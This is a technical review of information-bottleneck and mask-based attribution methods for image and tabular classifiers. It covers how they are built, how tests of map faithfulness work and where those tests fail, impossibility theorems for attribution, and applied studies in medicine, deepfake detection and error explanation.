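Latent units are hard to interpret because each can mix information from the whole input. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, prevent this mixing with a distributed information bottleneck. Each input feature has its own small encoder, which turns the feature's value into a noisy code without seeing the other features. A network of any complexity then predicts the output from all the codes together. The loss is

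−ln q(y|z₁, …, z_d) + β · Σ D(p(z_i|x_i)‖q(z_i))

where each q(z_i) is a standard Gaussian. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023), which applies the method to up to a hundred continuous inputs, explains why one bottleneck for the whole input would not do. If the input determines the output, a single bottleneck can pass a noisy copy of the output at every β, which gives no clue to where the information came from.

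Training starts with β near zero and raises it until no information passes, so a single run covers the whole range. The run in reverse shows the order in which features become useful enough to outweigh the penalty. For example, the unit from the cat-and-dog example matches the class 90% of the time. With exact mutual information, the first small amount of information passed about this unit gives (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 bits about the class per bit passed. Taken alone, the unit is therefore worth using only if β is below 0.64. The limit for a unit that matches 80% of the time is 0.36, so the better unit enters first as β falls.

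The order in which features enter does not always match their importance. If two features carry the same information, passing both adds more to the penalty than passing one, so one of them may enter late or not at all. Features may also matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two coins shows heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the label, but passing both takes two bits and gives one bit about it. Both channels therefore open together once β drops below 0.5. Starting with every channel open helps training find such pairs.

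In a dataset of bicycle rentals with 12 descriptors of the date, time and weather, the model used the hour of the day first. With two bits in total, the encoders distinguished commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, as well as hot from cold. With four bits, they also separated working days from days off, and the evening commute from the morning one. They separated winter from the warmer seasons only at 8 to 16 bits. LassoNet can't show such partial use of a feature, because it uses an L1 penalty to add or remove whole features. Other datasets had no short list of important features. For example, to classify mice by the levels of 77 proteins, the model needed information about many proteins at once.

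These models lose little accuracy on some problems and more on others. The root-mean-square error on bicycle rentals was 38.0, compared with 36.2 for the best unrestricted model and about 100 for a model that only adds up separate effects of the features. On two of the larger datasets the method did worse than several competitors.

Murphy and Bassett warn that readers can easily over-interpret the results. One bit of information about the hour can be the answer to a yes/no question, or it can consist of many slight distinctions between hours. The codes also show which values the model can distinguish, but not how the prediction changes from one value to another.

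### Thirty-six bottlenecks in a vision transformer

Murphy has since moved the channels inside a network. In a vision transformer, only the attention heads move information from one image patch to another. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* therefore puts a bottleneck on each of the 36 attention heads in ViT-Tiny, a small transformer with 12 blocks of three heads.

Each bottleneck turns the head's update for a patch into a noisy code, as Alemi and colleagues did with whole images, then decodes it and adds the result to the patch's vector. The loss includes a penalty on the information in each code, summed over heads and patches. The network has no class token and classifies the image by averaging the final patch vectors. If no information passes through the heads, each patch therefore contributes to the classification independently of the others.

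Murphy trained a separate model for each β on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for 1,000 epochs each. At the two extremes, a transformer with its attention removed reached 69.2% accuracy and the unmodified transformer reached 78.2%. All communication between patches thus adds 9 percentage points, and most images can be classified correctly without it.

Accuracy rose fastest with the first nats of information. Passing about one nat for every ten patches, or about 20 nats for an image of the usual size (196 patches), raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. A tenfold increase, to about one nat per patch, added only around 2 points more. Over much of the range, accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the information.

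A strong penalty also left most heads unused. A head counts as active here if it passes more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch. All 36 heads were active at β = 0.01, fourteen at β = 1, four at β = 4, and one at β = 10. The one active head at β = 10 was in the last block, so patches exchanged no information in the first eleven blocks. Even this head passed less than 0.5 nats to 99% of patches.

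The patches with the strongest updates suggested that this head marks repeated patterns. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 images, picked a random patch in each and pasted copies of it elsewhere in the image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, and its attention fell on the copies. One head in the β = 4 model responded in the same way, while another showed no systematic effect. Models trained from two other random seeds at β = 10 also had a head that seemed to respond to repetition, and its messages had much in common with those of the first. Repetition therefore seems to be unusually useful for the amount of information it takes to transmit under this strong penalty, at least in a small transformer on 100 classes. An ordinary transformer, trained without the penalty, may rely on repetition much less.

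A map of the penalty per patch shows which patches received information from elsewhere, so it differs from an IBA map. A patch with no penalty may still determine the answer, because its own content goes straight into the final average.

### Shaping the gradients instead

*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) changes the training but adds no gate. For each training image, the method computes a gradient that measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would make the classifier's probabilities more or less concentrated. A soft mask covers the areas where this gradient is strongest. One training term penalizes variation in the gradient outside the mask, and another encourages images with similar visible content to have similar gradients inside it. The finished network has the usual architecture and receives the whole image.

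Top-1 accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in all 20 combinations of five datasets and four networks, by 0.30 to 2.52 points. Some of these comparisons have no repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain gains in all 20. Training took about 2.4 times as long and used twice as much memory.

The evidence on the maps is less consistent. Shu applied existing attribution methods to the trained networks and averaged their scores. The insertion score improved by 1.0 to 14.4 points in all 12 combinations of network and fine-grained dataset, but the deletion score, where lower is better, got worse in 9 of them. For one network on photographs of dogs, the average insertion score rose from 51.5 to 65.6, and the deletion score rose from 7.5 to 13.3. Both scores would also rise if the classifier had only become more confident about incomplete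 pictures, even if the maps ranked the pixels no better than before.

In a control experiment on bird photographs, a random mask produced 3.2 points of the 10.7-point improvement in insertion. Choosing the mask by gradient therefore seems to matter, but it does not explain the whole gain. Shu says the method is not a classical information bottleneck. It blocks no signal, so the mask does not guarantee that the classifier can do without the rest of the image.

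### The case for building the bottleneck in

Murphy argues that post-hoc bottlenecks test a network under conditions it wasn't trained for, which casts doubt on whether the maps are faithful. Training with the bottleneck removes this objection. It also supports the stronger conclusion that a feature whose channel passes nothing plays no part in the model's predictions. For masks, this conclusion holds only if the selector doesn't leak the answer. The distributed bottleneck avoids that problem because each encoder sees only its own feature.

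Building in a bottleneck during training doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Information Bottleneck Approach to Spatial Attention Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports lower error rates than standard networks for image classifiers trained with an attention map under an information penalty. With a wide residual network, the error fell from 19.3% to 17.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 26.5% to 15.5% on a set of bird species. The standard figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. With another network, VGG, a plain variational bottleneck without an attention map cut the CIFAR-100 error from 30.6% to 22.9%, and the full method reached 20.9%, so most of that improvement doesn't depend on having a map.

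*AIM* (2025), which trains sparse masks at several depths of an image network, also reports better classification. Extra sparsity helped on Waterbirds and TravelingBirds, two datasets on which backgrounds can mislead a classifier. A network that has to discard most of the picture has less opportunity to rely on the background, which may explain the improvement. When the evidence is spread over a long text, as in the film reviews, forcing sparsity can remove evidence the model needs.

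The more serious objection is that most classifiers people want explained already exist, and few were trained with a bottleneck. A hospital that wants to know why its current system flagged a patient can't learn that from a new system. Replacing the old system also means training and testing a new one, and Murphy's approach requires a separate model for each information budget. Even with no penalty, his bottlenecked models were up to about one point less accurate than the unmodified transformer. Built-in bottlenecks are a better choice when the model hasn't been built yet, or when the question is about the data rather than a particular classifier, such as what drives bicycle rentals.

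Even if a bottlenecked copy trained from an existing classifier agrees with the original, the copy's map may not show what the original uses. In Murphy's results, the transformer without attention, whose patches never exchange information, gave class probabilities close to those of the unmodified one for most images.

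## Testing whether a map is faithful

For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows what the correct relevance map looks like, so researchers test maps indirectly. They remove the parts of the input that a map marks and see how the prediction changes, compare the map with outlines drawn by people, scramble the network's weights, or build a network whose workings they already know. Bottleneck maps have done well on most of these tests, but nearly all the results come from the people who proposed the methods.

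### Removing regions in order of relevance

The most common test replaces regions of the input one at a time and runs the classifier after each replacement. If the map is good, the score falls quickly when the most relevant regions are removed first (MoRF) and stays high for a long time when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). Deletion removes pixels in MoRF order and measures the area under the score curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better.

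The stop-sign classifier shows why both orders are useful. It answers "stop sign" if it sees red or eight sides. Add a third unit for the background, which the second stage ignores. Removing one unit never changes the answer and removing all three always does, so maps differ only after two removals (with ties broken at random):

| Map marks | Two least relevant units removed | Two most relevant units removed |
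|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | stop sign | other |
| Colour only | stop sign | stop sign half of the time |
| Background only | other | stop sign |

LeRF removal can't tell the first two maps apart, because colour alone is sufficient. MoRF removal exposes the missing cue.

Schulz and colleagues combined the two orders when they introduced IBA in 2020. They divided each photograph into tiles, replaced the tiles with a constant value, and rescaled the classifier's probability so that 1 meant its usual performance and 0 its performance on fully degraded images. Their degradation score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which is 0 for a random ranking.

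Sensitivity-n tests the sizes of the relevance values as well as their order. The tester sets n random pixels to zero and records the drop in the classifier's score and the total relevance of those pixels, then repeats this many times and computes the correlation between the two. A map without negative values, such as IBA's, can't predict when removing pixels will raise the score. With single pixels, every method that Schulz and colleagues tested had a correlation between 0 and 0.1, so they switched to 8 × 8 tiles. IBA then had the highest correlation on both of their networks once the masks covered more than 2% of the image. For smaller masks, the best method was occlusion, which hides one tile at a time and uses the drop in score as the tile's relevance, almost the same quantity that the test measures.

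### The 2020 benchmark

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using the ImageNet validation photographs. The table gives the best result among three values of β for IBA and the best result among the other methods:

| Test | IBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.573 | 0.565 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.573 | 0.577 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
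| Degradation, VGG-16, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Object box, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Object box, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 (LRP) |

Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by a grid search that maximised the degradation score, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had recommended. IBA's small leads in degradation are therefore somewhat suspect, since a lead of 0.008 could easily come from that search.

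The LeRF half of the test also resembles IBA's own objective, since both replace supposedly unimportant parts and require the class probability to stay high. But the test paints tiles of the photograph a constant colour, whereas IBA adds noise at an inner layer, so the result does show that the map carries over to a different kind of removal. A test that masks the input would show much less if it used the same fill and the same measure of fidelity that were used to fit the map.

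### Overlap with the object

The box test in the last two rows compares a map with the box that people drew around an object, without running the classifier on altered images. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the map's n highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 photographs whose boxes covered less than a third of the image, and a random map scored 0.167. They rejected the simpler measure of adding up all the relevance inside the box because a few extreme pixels could dominate the sum. The plain gradient had come first on ResNet-50 by that measure.

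IBA's lead of 0.152 on both networks is large, and the grid search didn't optimise this score. But the test measures agreement with people. If the classifier recognises locomotives by their tracks, a faithful map will mark the tracks and score low. A method could score high without using the network at all, just by outlining the most prominent object.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, which introduced InputIBA, argues that the box score uses only the ranks of the pixels and ignores how much relevance lies outside the box. It proposes the effective heat ratio instead, which takes the pixels above a threshold, divides the relevance inside the box by the number of those pixels, and averages the result over many thresholds. On 1,000 photographs, InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. Guided backpropagation, which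 uses modified gradients, scored 0.421, higher than IBA, although earlier work had shown that it largely reconstructs image features instead of explaining the prediction.

The Pointing Game counts a hit whenever a map's highest-ranked pixel lies inside the object's box, so large boxes make chance hits more likely. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 13 methods and eight image networks. A randomly chosen pixel scored a hit on 61% of the images. Grad-CAM reached 100% on three networks, but only 51%, 55% and 60% of its relevance on those networks lay within the object's exact outline. The random level for that second measure was 18%, so Grad-CAM did find the objects, but only roughly, which its perfect Pointing Game scores did not show.

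Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that most of the class-specific methods they tried marked the lesion on breast scans with malignant tumours, yet the methods differed a good deal in removal tests. Judging maps by their looks, which is especially tempting in medicine, can miss such differences.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In the randomisation test, the tester replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, recomputes the map, and continues layer by layer towards the input. The tester then compares each new map with the original using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images.

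Schulz and colleagues ran the test on 200 photographs. Randomising only the final layer lowered the mean similarity of IBA's maps by about 0.4. The similarity fell further for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The maps from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) stayed similar even when much of the network was random. The result for the Readout Bottleneck is not very informative, because they didn't retrain its mask predictor for the randomised network. In the InputIBA paper's version of the test, with 1,000 photographs, the similarity of InputIBA's maps quickly fell towards zero.

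A method that returned random noise would pass this test, so passing is a weak requirement. Failing is more informative, and it also casts doubt on the other tests. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the weights, yet the method scored 0.491 for degradation on ResNet-50, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.401. One possible reason is that removing the edges and textures of the main object disrupts almost any classifier.

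### What the tester puts in the gaps

Every removal test needs a fill, so the off-distribution problem that distorts fitted masks also affects the tests.

The choice of fill can also affect which method ranks best, even for a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.1, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9. Setting each to zero changes the classifier's score by 0.3 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear classifiers in general, filling with zeros favours methods such as integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

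They found the same instability in practice. When they compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs using ResNet-50, the deletion ranking depended strongly on the fill. The insertion ranking was much steadier across 11 fills, but for a poor reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. The methods that scored best were those that brought the image closer to the training data fastest. For most fills, the classifier even predicted a class confidently from an image of fill alone.

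Poolpol and colleagues give a striking example from a transformer that sorts breast scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test once with black patches, darker than anything in the scans, and once with attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation altogether. Lower is better:

| Ranking | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
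| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did much better than chance, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, the same maps clearly beat a random ranking. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the exact order of the methods may not hold for stronger models. The choice of masking doesn't always have this effect. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trends in its comparison of ten methods stayed the same with black pixels, blur and noise.

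A sensible precaution is to choose the fill before seeing any results, then repeat the test with a different fill. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for explaining a newer type of image network, chose its settings on separate images, used the average colour as the main fill, and repeated the test on the same 1,000 held-out images with a blur instead.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Remove and retrain (ROAR) avoids testing a network on unfamiliar inputs by training a new one on the masked images. The tester computes a map for every image in the dataset, replaces a fixed share of the pixels in each, starting with the highest-ranked, trains a network from scratch on the result, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. Each mapping method needs a new network for each share of pixels, which is why the InputIBA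 paper used the small CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet.

When the researchers used integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy hardly changed until 70% were gone. It dropped much sooner with IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth mask of fixed area. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the bottleneck methods, but smoothing InputIBA's maps nearly closed the gap. Some of the ROAR score therefore depends on a map's texture, regardless of what the classifier uses, because scattered missing pixels are easier to fill in from their neighbours than a solid hole is.

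A deeper problem with ROAR is that the retrained network may use evidence that the original ignored. If a road-sign classifier relies entirely on colour, a faithful map marks colour. But a new network trained without colour can learn to count sides and be just as accurate, so the test result would wrongly suggest that colour is unimportant.

The new network can also learn from the shape of the hole. If a map marks the exact silhouette of each bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can recognise the species from its outline. Accuracy stays high, and the map scores poorly because it was precise. The same leakage let L2X classify a digit from the position of one pixel. Training the new network on random masks, as EVAL-X does, prevents it from learning to associate hole shapes with species, but then the map's holes are again unlike most of those in the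 training data.

### Networks with a planted answer

A network trained on data with a known rule may not use that rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy without using the objects at the centre, so they set the weights by hand as well.

Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours and outputs the most common colour. Its first part contains a detector for each colour. For a target colour (R, G, B), three small circuits each output 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The detector adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero, so it responds only when all three match. The rest of the network counts the matching pixels. The correct map follows from this design.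 Every pixel of the chosen colour counts equally for the answer, every pixel of a competing colour counts equally against it, and the background has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the maps with this answer by F1 score, and a method passed if it scored at least 0.5. The main tests covered seven methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| IBA, Grad-CAM, extremal perturbations | Pass for evidence in favour of the answer, the only kind they can mark |
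| DeepSHAP | Passes if the sign is ignored, fails if it has to separate evidence for and against |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Pass only with the true background colour as the fill |
| LIME | Depends on how the image is divided into regions |

IBA was the most faithful of the three methods in the first row. Extremal perturbations found the right pixels but also marked many others, and enlargement blurred Grad-CAM's maps. Changing the fill from the true dark grey (20 in each colour channel) to pure black made integrated gradients fail a test it had passed.

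This is the best independent evidence for a bottleneck method. Three of the researchers had worked on InputIBA, but none had developed IBA. However, Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer for the methods in the first row to allow for their coarse maps, and didn't penalize those methods for leaving out negative evidence. IBA did less well in the digit-counting task, where the correct map included the digits on both sides of the comparison. Passing the test also proves little in general, because the test can only show that a method fails on some network. The tested networks had no attention layers, so the result doesn't extend to transformers.

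The same laboratory can test the tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n and correlated each ranking with the true one. They did this for a network that ignores unfamiliar colours and for one that responds to them erratically, as a trained network might:

| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
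| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion scores did not show which methods were faithful on the erratic network, and even on the other network their ranking of the methods was only loosely related to how faithful the methods actually were. These results come from one artificial task, but they are consistent with what Picard and colleagues found on photographs.

A test can stay closer to real networks by using a trained classifier to generate features with a known effect on its output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) uses such features to check whether explanation methods satisfy the axioms they are supposed to.

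### Where bottleneck methods stand now

Most recent comparisons that include bottleneck methods come from papers proposing a new one. In the 2025 CoIBA paper's deletion and insertion tests on vision transformers, CoIBA did best, and the original IBA did worse than the best method without a bottleneck. Zhu and colleagues report that their scaling method beat M2IB at its usual β and six methods without a bottleneck, including Grad-CAM and RISE, which averages random masks. In *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025), where the bottleneck acts during training, many of the gains in locating objects are tiny. For example, the pixel accuracy of plain gradient maps on bird photographs rose from 78.31% to 78.32%.

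The benchmarks by Nishankar and colleagues and by Poolpol and colleagues, neither of whom were proposing a new bottleneck method, include no bottleneck methods. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods they tested on each of eight networks and found an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings. Between ResNet-50 and a transformer with a simplified form of attention, the correlation was 0.17. A method's lead on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in the 2020 results is therefore weak evidence that it would lead on newer architectures.

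Any future comparison would also have to account for whether each method's map is specific to the class being tested. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, so that they no longer explained a particular class, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random level of 0.512. Part of the advantage of class-specific methods thus comes from explaining the same class that the test measures. A bottleneck fitted to one class has this advantage over an attention map that is the same for every class.

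Elisha and colleagues point out that the usual tests also don't check whether a map explains why the classifier chose one class over another, which people often want to know. For example, a map for "husky" may mark fur. Removing the fur lowers the probability of "husky", so the map does well on deletion, but the removal may lower the probability of "shih-tzu" just as much. They propose tracking the difference between the two probabilities while removing the marked pixels.

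### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than guessing for certain questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on one or more reference inputs. It is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients, which are both widely used, meet both conditions.

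Suppose a model with a single feature outputs 0 at the reference point and 2 at the input being explained. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 2, whether the output is rising at that input or has peaked earlier and is now falling. The score therefore doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features by changing the model far from the input until the score takes any desired value, while keeping its behaviour near the input the same. This requires a reference outside the neighbourhood of the input and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes ordinary neural networks. For any rule that uses only the score to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, the worst-case probabilities of being right about each add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

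Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly, as if it applied to every attribution method. IBA's bits don't add up to a difference in predictions, and neither do the mask values from a sparsity penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem seems to cover the scaling method of Zhu and colleagues, with the units of a layer in place of input features. That method's contributions add up to the difference in score between full strength and zero, and if the second stage only added up separate effects, each unit would be assigned its own effect.

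A map that the theorem doesn't cover may still be uninformative about small changes. For example, a region's high score in bits doesn't show whether brightening it would raise or lower the probability. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. These could beat SHAP and integrated gradients on simple tables of data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The researchers recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, running a classifier with a region masked directly tests whether it can do without that region.

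*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that largely duplicate one another. Of two equally accurate classifiers, one may rely on the first feature and the other on its duplicate. When the two features are perfectly interchangeable, a single ranking for all such classifiers can match what they use at most half of the time. The result holds for any attribution method that meets a symmetry condition, except methods that give every feature the same score. It limits claims about which feature matters in general, but a map can still be right about one network.

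## What the maps have shown about classifiers

Most applied studies compare maps with the regions specialists would mark. A map can match those regions even if the classifier relies on them for an unexpected reason, or relies just as much on regions the map leaves out. Editing the input and rerunning the classifier can settle many of these doubts, but few studies have done more than the standard removal tests.

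### Deepfake detectors and human annotators

*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* applied IBA to two networks that decide whether a video of a face is genuine. The Xception network receives single frames, while the VGG11 network receives optical flow, which is how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Inserting the bottleneck hardly changed their accuracy, which fell from 81.51% to 81.47% for Xception and from 79.96% to 79.87% for VGG11. The Xception maps mostly marked the mouth and the area around the brows, eyes and forehead. Within that area, they tended to mark the forehead in fakes and the eyes in genuine videos.

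As a check, eight annotators marked the regions that gave away each of 27 fake videos. The region that most annotators chose was also in Xception's map for 63% of the videos and in VGG11's for 41%. Of the regions that the maps marked, 41% for Xception and 50% for VGG11 were among the annotators' top three. The paper calls the agreement moderate, but it may be no better than chance. There were only six regions, so if every video had three top regions, half of the regions picked at random would be among them.

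The paper also reports that the maps were stable over time. In fakes, the marked areas of consecutive frames overlapped by 82% for Xception and 76% for VGG11. But the formula for its "temporal consistency score" only gives the average share of the frame that the map marks. That share was 86% for VGG11, and two unrelated maps of that size would overlap by about 76% anyway. Xception's maps covered 43% of the frame, so its 82% overlap is well above the roughly 27% expected by chance and does show stability.

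Editing the videos would be a more direct check. Where the original footage exists, an experimenter could paste the genuine forehead into the fake and see whether the score for "fake" falls. The detector may respond to the seam left by the paste, so the experimenter should also paste in a genuine region from outside the marked area as a comparison.

### Blood cells and blood vessels

*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina et al., 2023) studied a classifier that identifies subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia. The classifier receives images of many white blood cells from one patient, gives each cell a weight and predicts a single diagnosis. The weights show which cells mattered. To see which pixels mattered within those cells, the researchers compared maps from IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and LRP on two datasets, one with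 106 patients and one with 242 blood smears and 81,214 cells.

On the larger dataset, IBA marked granules, abnormal cytoplasm and structures in the nucleus, which help to identify the type of cell. An expert had annotated a few of the cells, and all four methods agreed with the expert on the first two examples shown, but only sometimes on the others. Grad-CAM did best on the smaller dataset, while InputIBA and LRP did best in the insertion and deletion tests on the larger one. The classifier was right about only 65% of patients in one dataset and 68% in the other, so even a faithful map may show unreliable evidence.

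A mark on the nucleus doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the nucleus's size, outline, texture or colour. Finding out requires changing one of these while keeping the others fixed, for example changing the colour but not the outline. On the smaller dataset, IBA also marked red blood cells around the white cell. These might carry information about the disease, or about how a laboratory stained the slide. Pasting the white cell into surroundings from a patient with a different diagnosis would show whether the surroundings affect the prediction.

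Sunger and colleagues came closer to identifying a property with SSplain, whose maps ranked wide and twisted retinal vessels highly. To check this, they compared each method's highest-ranked pixels with the curvature at each pixel and the average width of each branch. SSplain matched both measures best, even after they adjusted for methods that ranked empty background highly.

The fit's starting point might have contributed to this result. SSplain initially sets each mask value in proportion to the pixel's brightness, so if wide vessels are also brighter, they start with higher values. Brightness can't explain the whole map, though, because the map for a sample image changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. The match still doesn't show that the classifier responds to twisting, since twisted stretches may differ from straight ones in other ways. Because the images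 show only vessels on black, it should be fairly easy to test this by redrawing a twisted vessel as a straight one of the same width and checking whether the predicted grade falls.

### Diagnosis from several kinds of data

Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, built the selection in during training. For each patient, SMILE picks a fixed number of items from each kind of data, such as genes, patches of a scan or connections between brain regions, and the classifier receives nothing else. The researchers also trained versions that picked the items at random:

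| Task | Learned selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 85.1% | 67.1% |
| Severity of COVID-19 | 92.4% | 80.3% |
| Grade of glaucoma (agreement beyond chance) | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Major depression | 67.4% | 63.9% |

The learned selection clearly helps on the first three tasks. For depression, always guessing the more common answer would be right about 52% of the time, so random selections provide roughly three quarters of the improvement over that baseline. Much of the evidence must be redundant, and the selected items are one of many sets that would work.

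In six of ten training runs of a depression classifier, the selected parts of the brain scan clustered towards the back of the brain, where a large meta-analysis had found thinner cortex in people with depression. The other four runs did not converge on that pattern, yet accuracy varied little between runs. The maps for patients and healthy people also overlapped substantially. A classifier can use the same region in everyone and decide based on the value there, so the overlap doesn't indicate a fault. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the marked regions as biomarkers.

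For the genetic data, the evidence is a list of publications that link the selected genes to the disease. This is a weak check because researchers have linked many genes to cancer. The study cited for TEX10, one of the genes selected for breast cancer, is about colorectal cancer. Repeating the literature search for randomly chosen genes would show how often such links turn up by chance.

SMILE could also leak the answer through its choice of items. Yang and colleagues prove that its objective without the information penalty is the same as INVASE's, and INVASE leaked. One test would be to apply the mask chosen for a severely ill patient to a mildly ill patient's data. If the prediction changed to "severe" but stayed "mild" with masks from other mildly ill patients, the mask would be revealing the diagnosis.

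### Mistakes drawn as cartoons

A pixel map of a misclassified photograph often marks only the main object, which doesn't explain the error. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) masks wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A few coarse coefficients can describe a large smooth area, while a sharp edge takes many fine ones, so an L1 penalty on the mask penalizes sharp detail more than blur. The method, CartoonX, returns a simplified picture in which any remaining detail should matter to the prediction. In a photograph of a sports car, it blurred the dogs and another car, so the classifier could make its prediction without their details.

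The most interesting pictures explain mistakes by MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image classifier:

| Photograph | Prediction | What the researchers see in the CartoonX picture |
|---|---|---|
| A man holding a dog | diaper | The man is holding a baby |
| A dog on a leopard-patterned chair | Egyptian cat | The dog's head joins the chair to form a cat |
| A man in a striped sweater, from behind | screw | The stripes look like the thread of a screw |

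On 100 random photographs, randomising all but the highest-ranked coefficients disturbed the classifier's output less with CartoonX's ranking than with other methods' rankings. This supports the claim that the selected coefficients are nearly sufficient, but it doesn't test the interpretations in the table, which depend on what a person recognises in the picture. CartoonX displays its result in grey, without noise, whereas the fit used colour and filled the gaps with noise, so the picture people interpret was never tested as an input during the fit. The researchers could make no sense of some other pictures.

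Simple edits to the images could test these explanations. If the classifier still outputs "Egyptian cat" after someone covers the chair with plain fabric, the leopard pattern wasn't necessary for that label. Putting a cushion in the man's arms would test whether his pose is enough to produce the label "diaper".

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) found the blurry areas in CartoonX pictures hard to interpret and addressed this with a later method, ShearletX, in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. They added a penalty on the total brightness of the picture and replaced wavelets with shearlets, which are long, slanted patterns. Fewer shearlets than wavelets are needed to describe an edge. The ShearletX pictures for two more MobileNetV3-Small mistakes show a crab in a photograph of clothes hangers and an iron in a photograph of a football.

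Masks can also create shapes that weren't in the photograph. On a picture of a barn, an unrestricted pixel mask created the outline of an artificial barn, which raised the score for "barn" without explaining the original prediction. Kolek and colleagues measure this by counting the edges that appear only after masking, as a share of the edges in the original. On 500 photographs, unrestricted pixel masks scored extremely high and ShearletX scored low. Kolek and colleagues also prove that masking wavelets or shearlets can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image. A mask could still mislead without new edges, because blurring a dog's face may be enough to make it look like a baby's.

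### Confidence from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for very small sufficient sets of pixels. Their search repeatedly replaces the pixel whose loss should lower the classifier's confidence least with an average value, then restores pixels in reverse order until the classifier is confident again. On CIFAR-10, three networks needed on average less than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50 scattered dots, to be 99% confident. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the photograph to be 90% confident, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For example, they traced the plate and the table for a pizza and lay in the sky for a traffic light.

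ResNet18, one of the networks, correctly classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images from a selected 5% of their pixels, almost as many as from complete images (95.2%). With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, it did no better than guessing, which would give 10%. Four human participants identified only 19.2% of images from the selected pixels.
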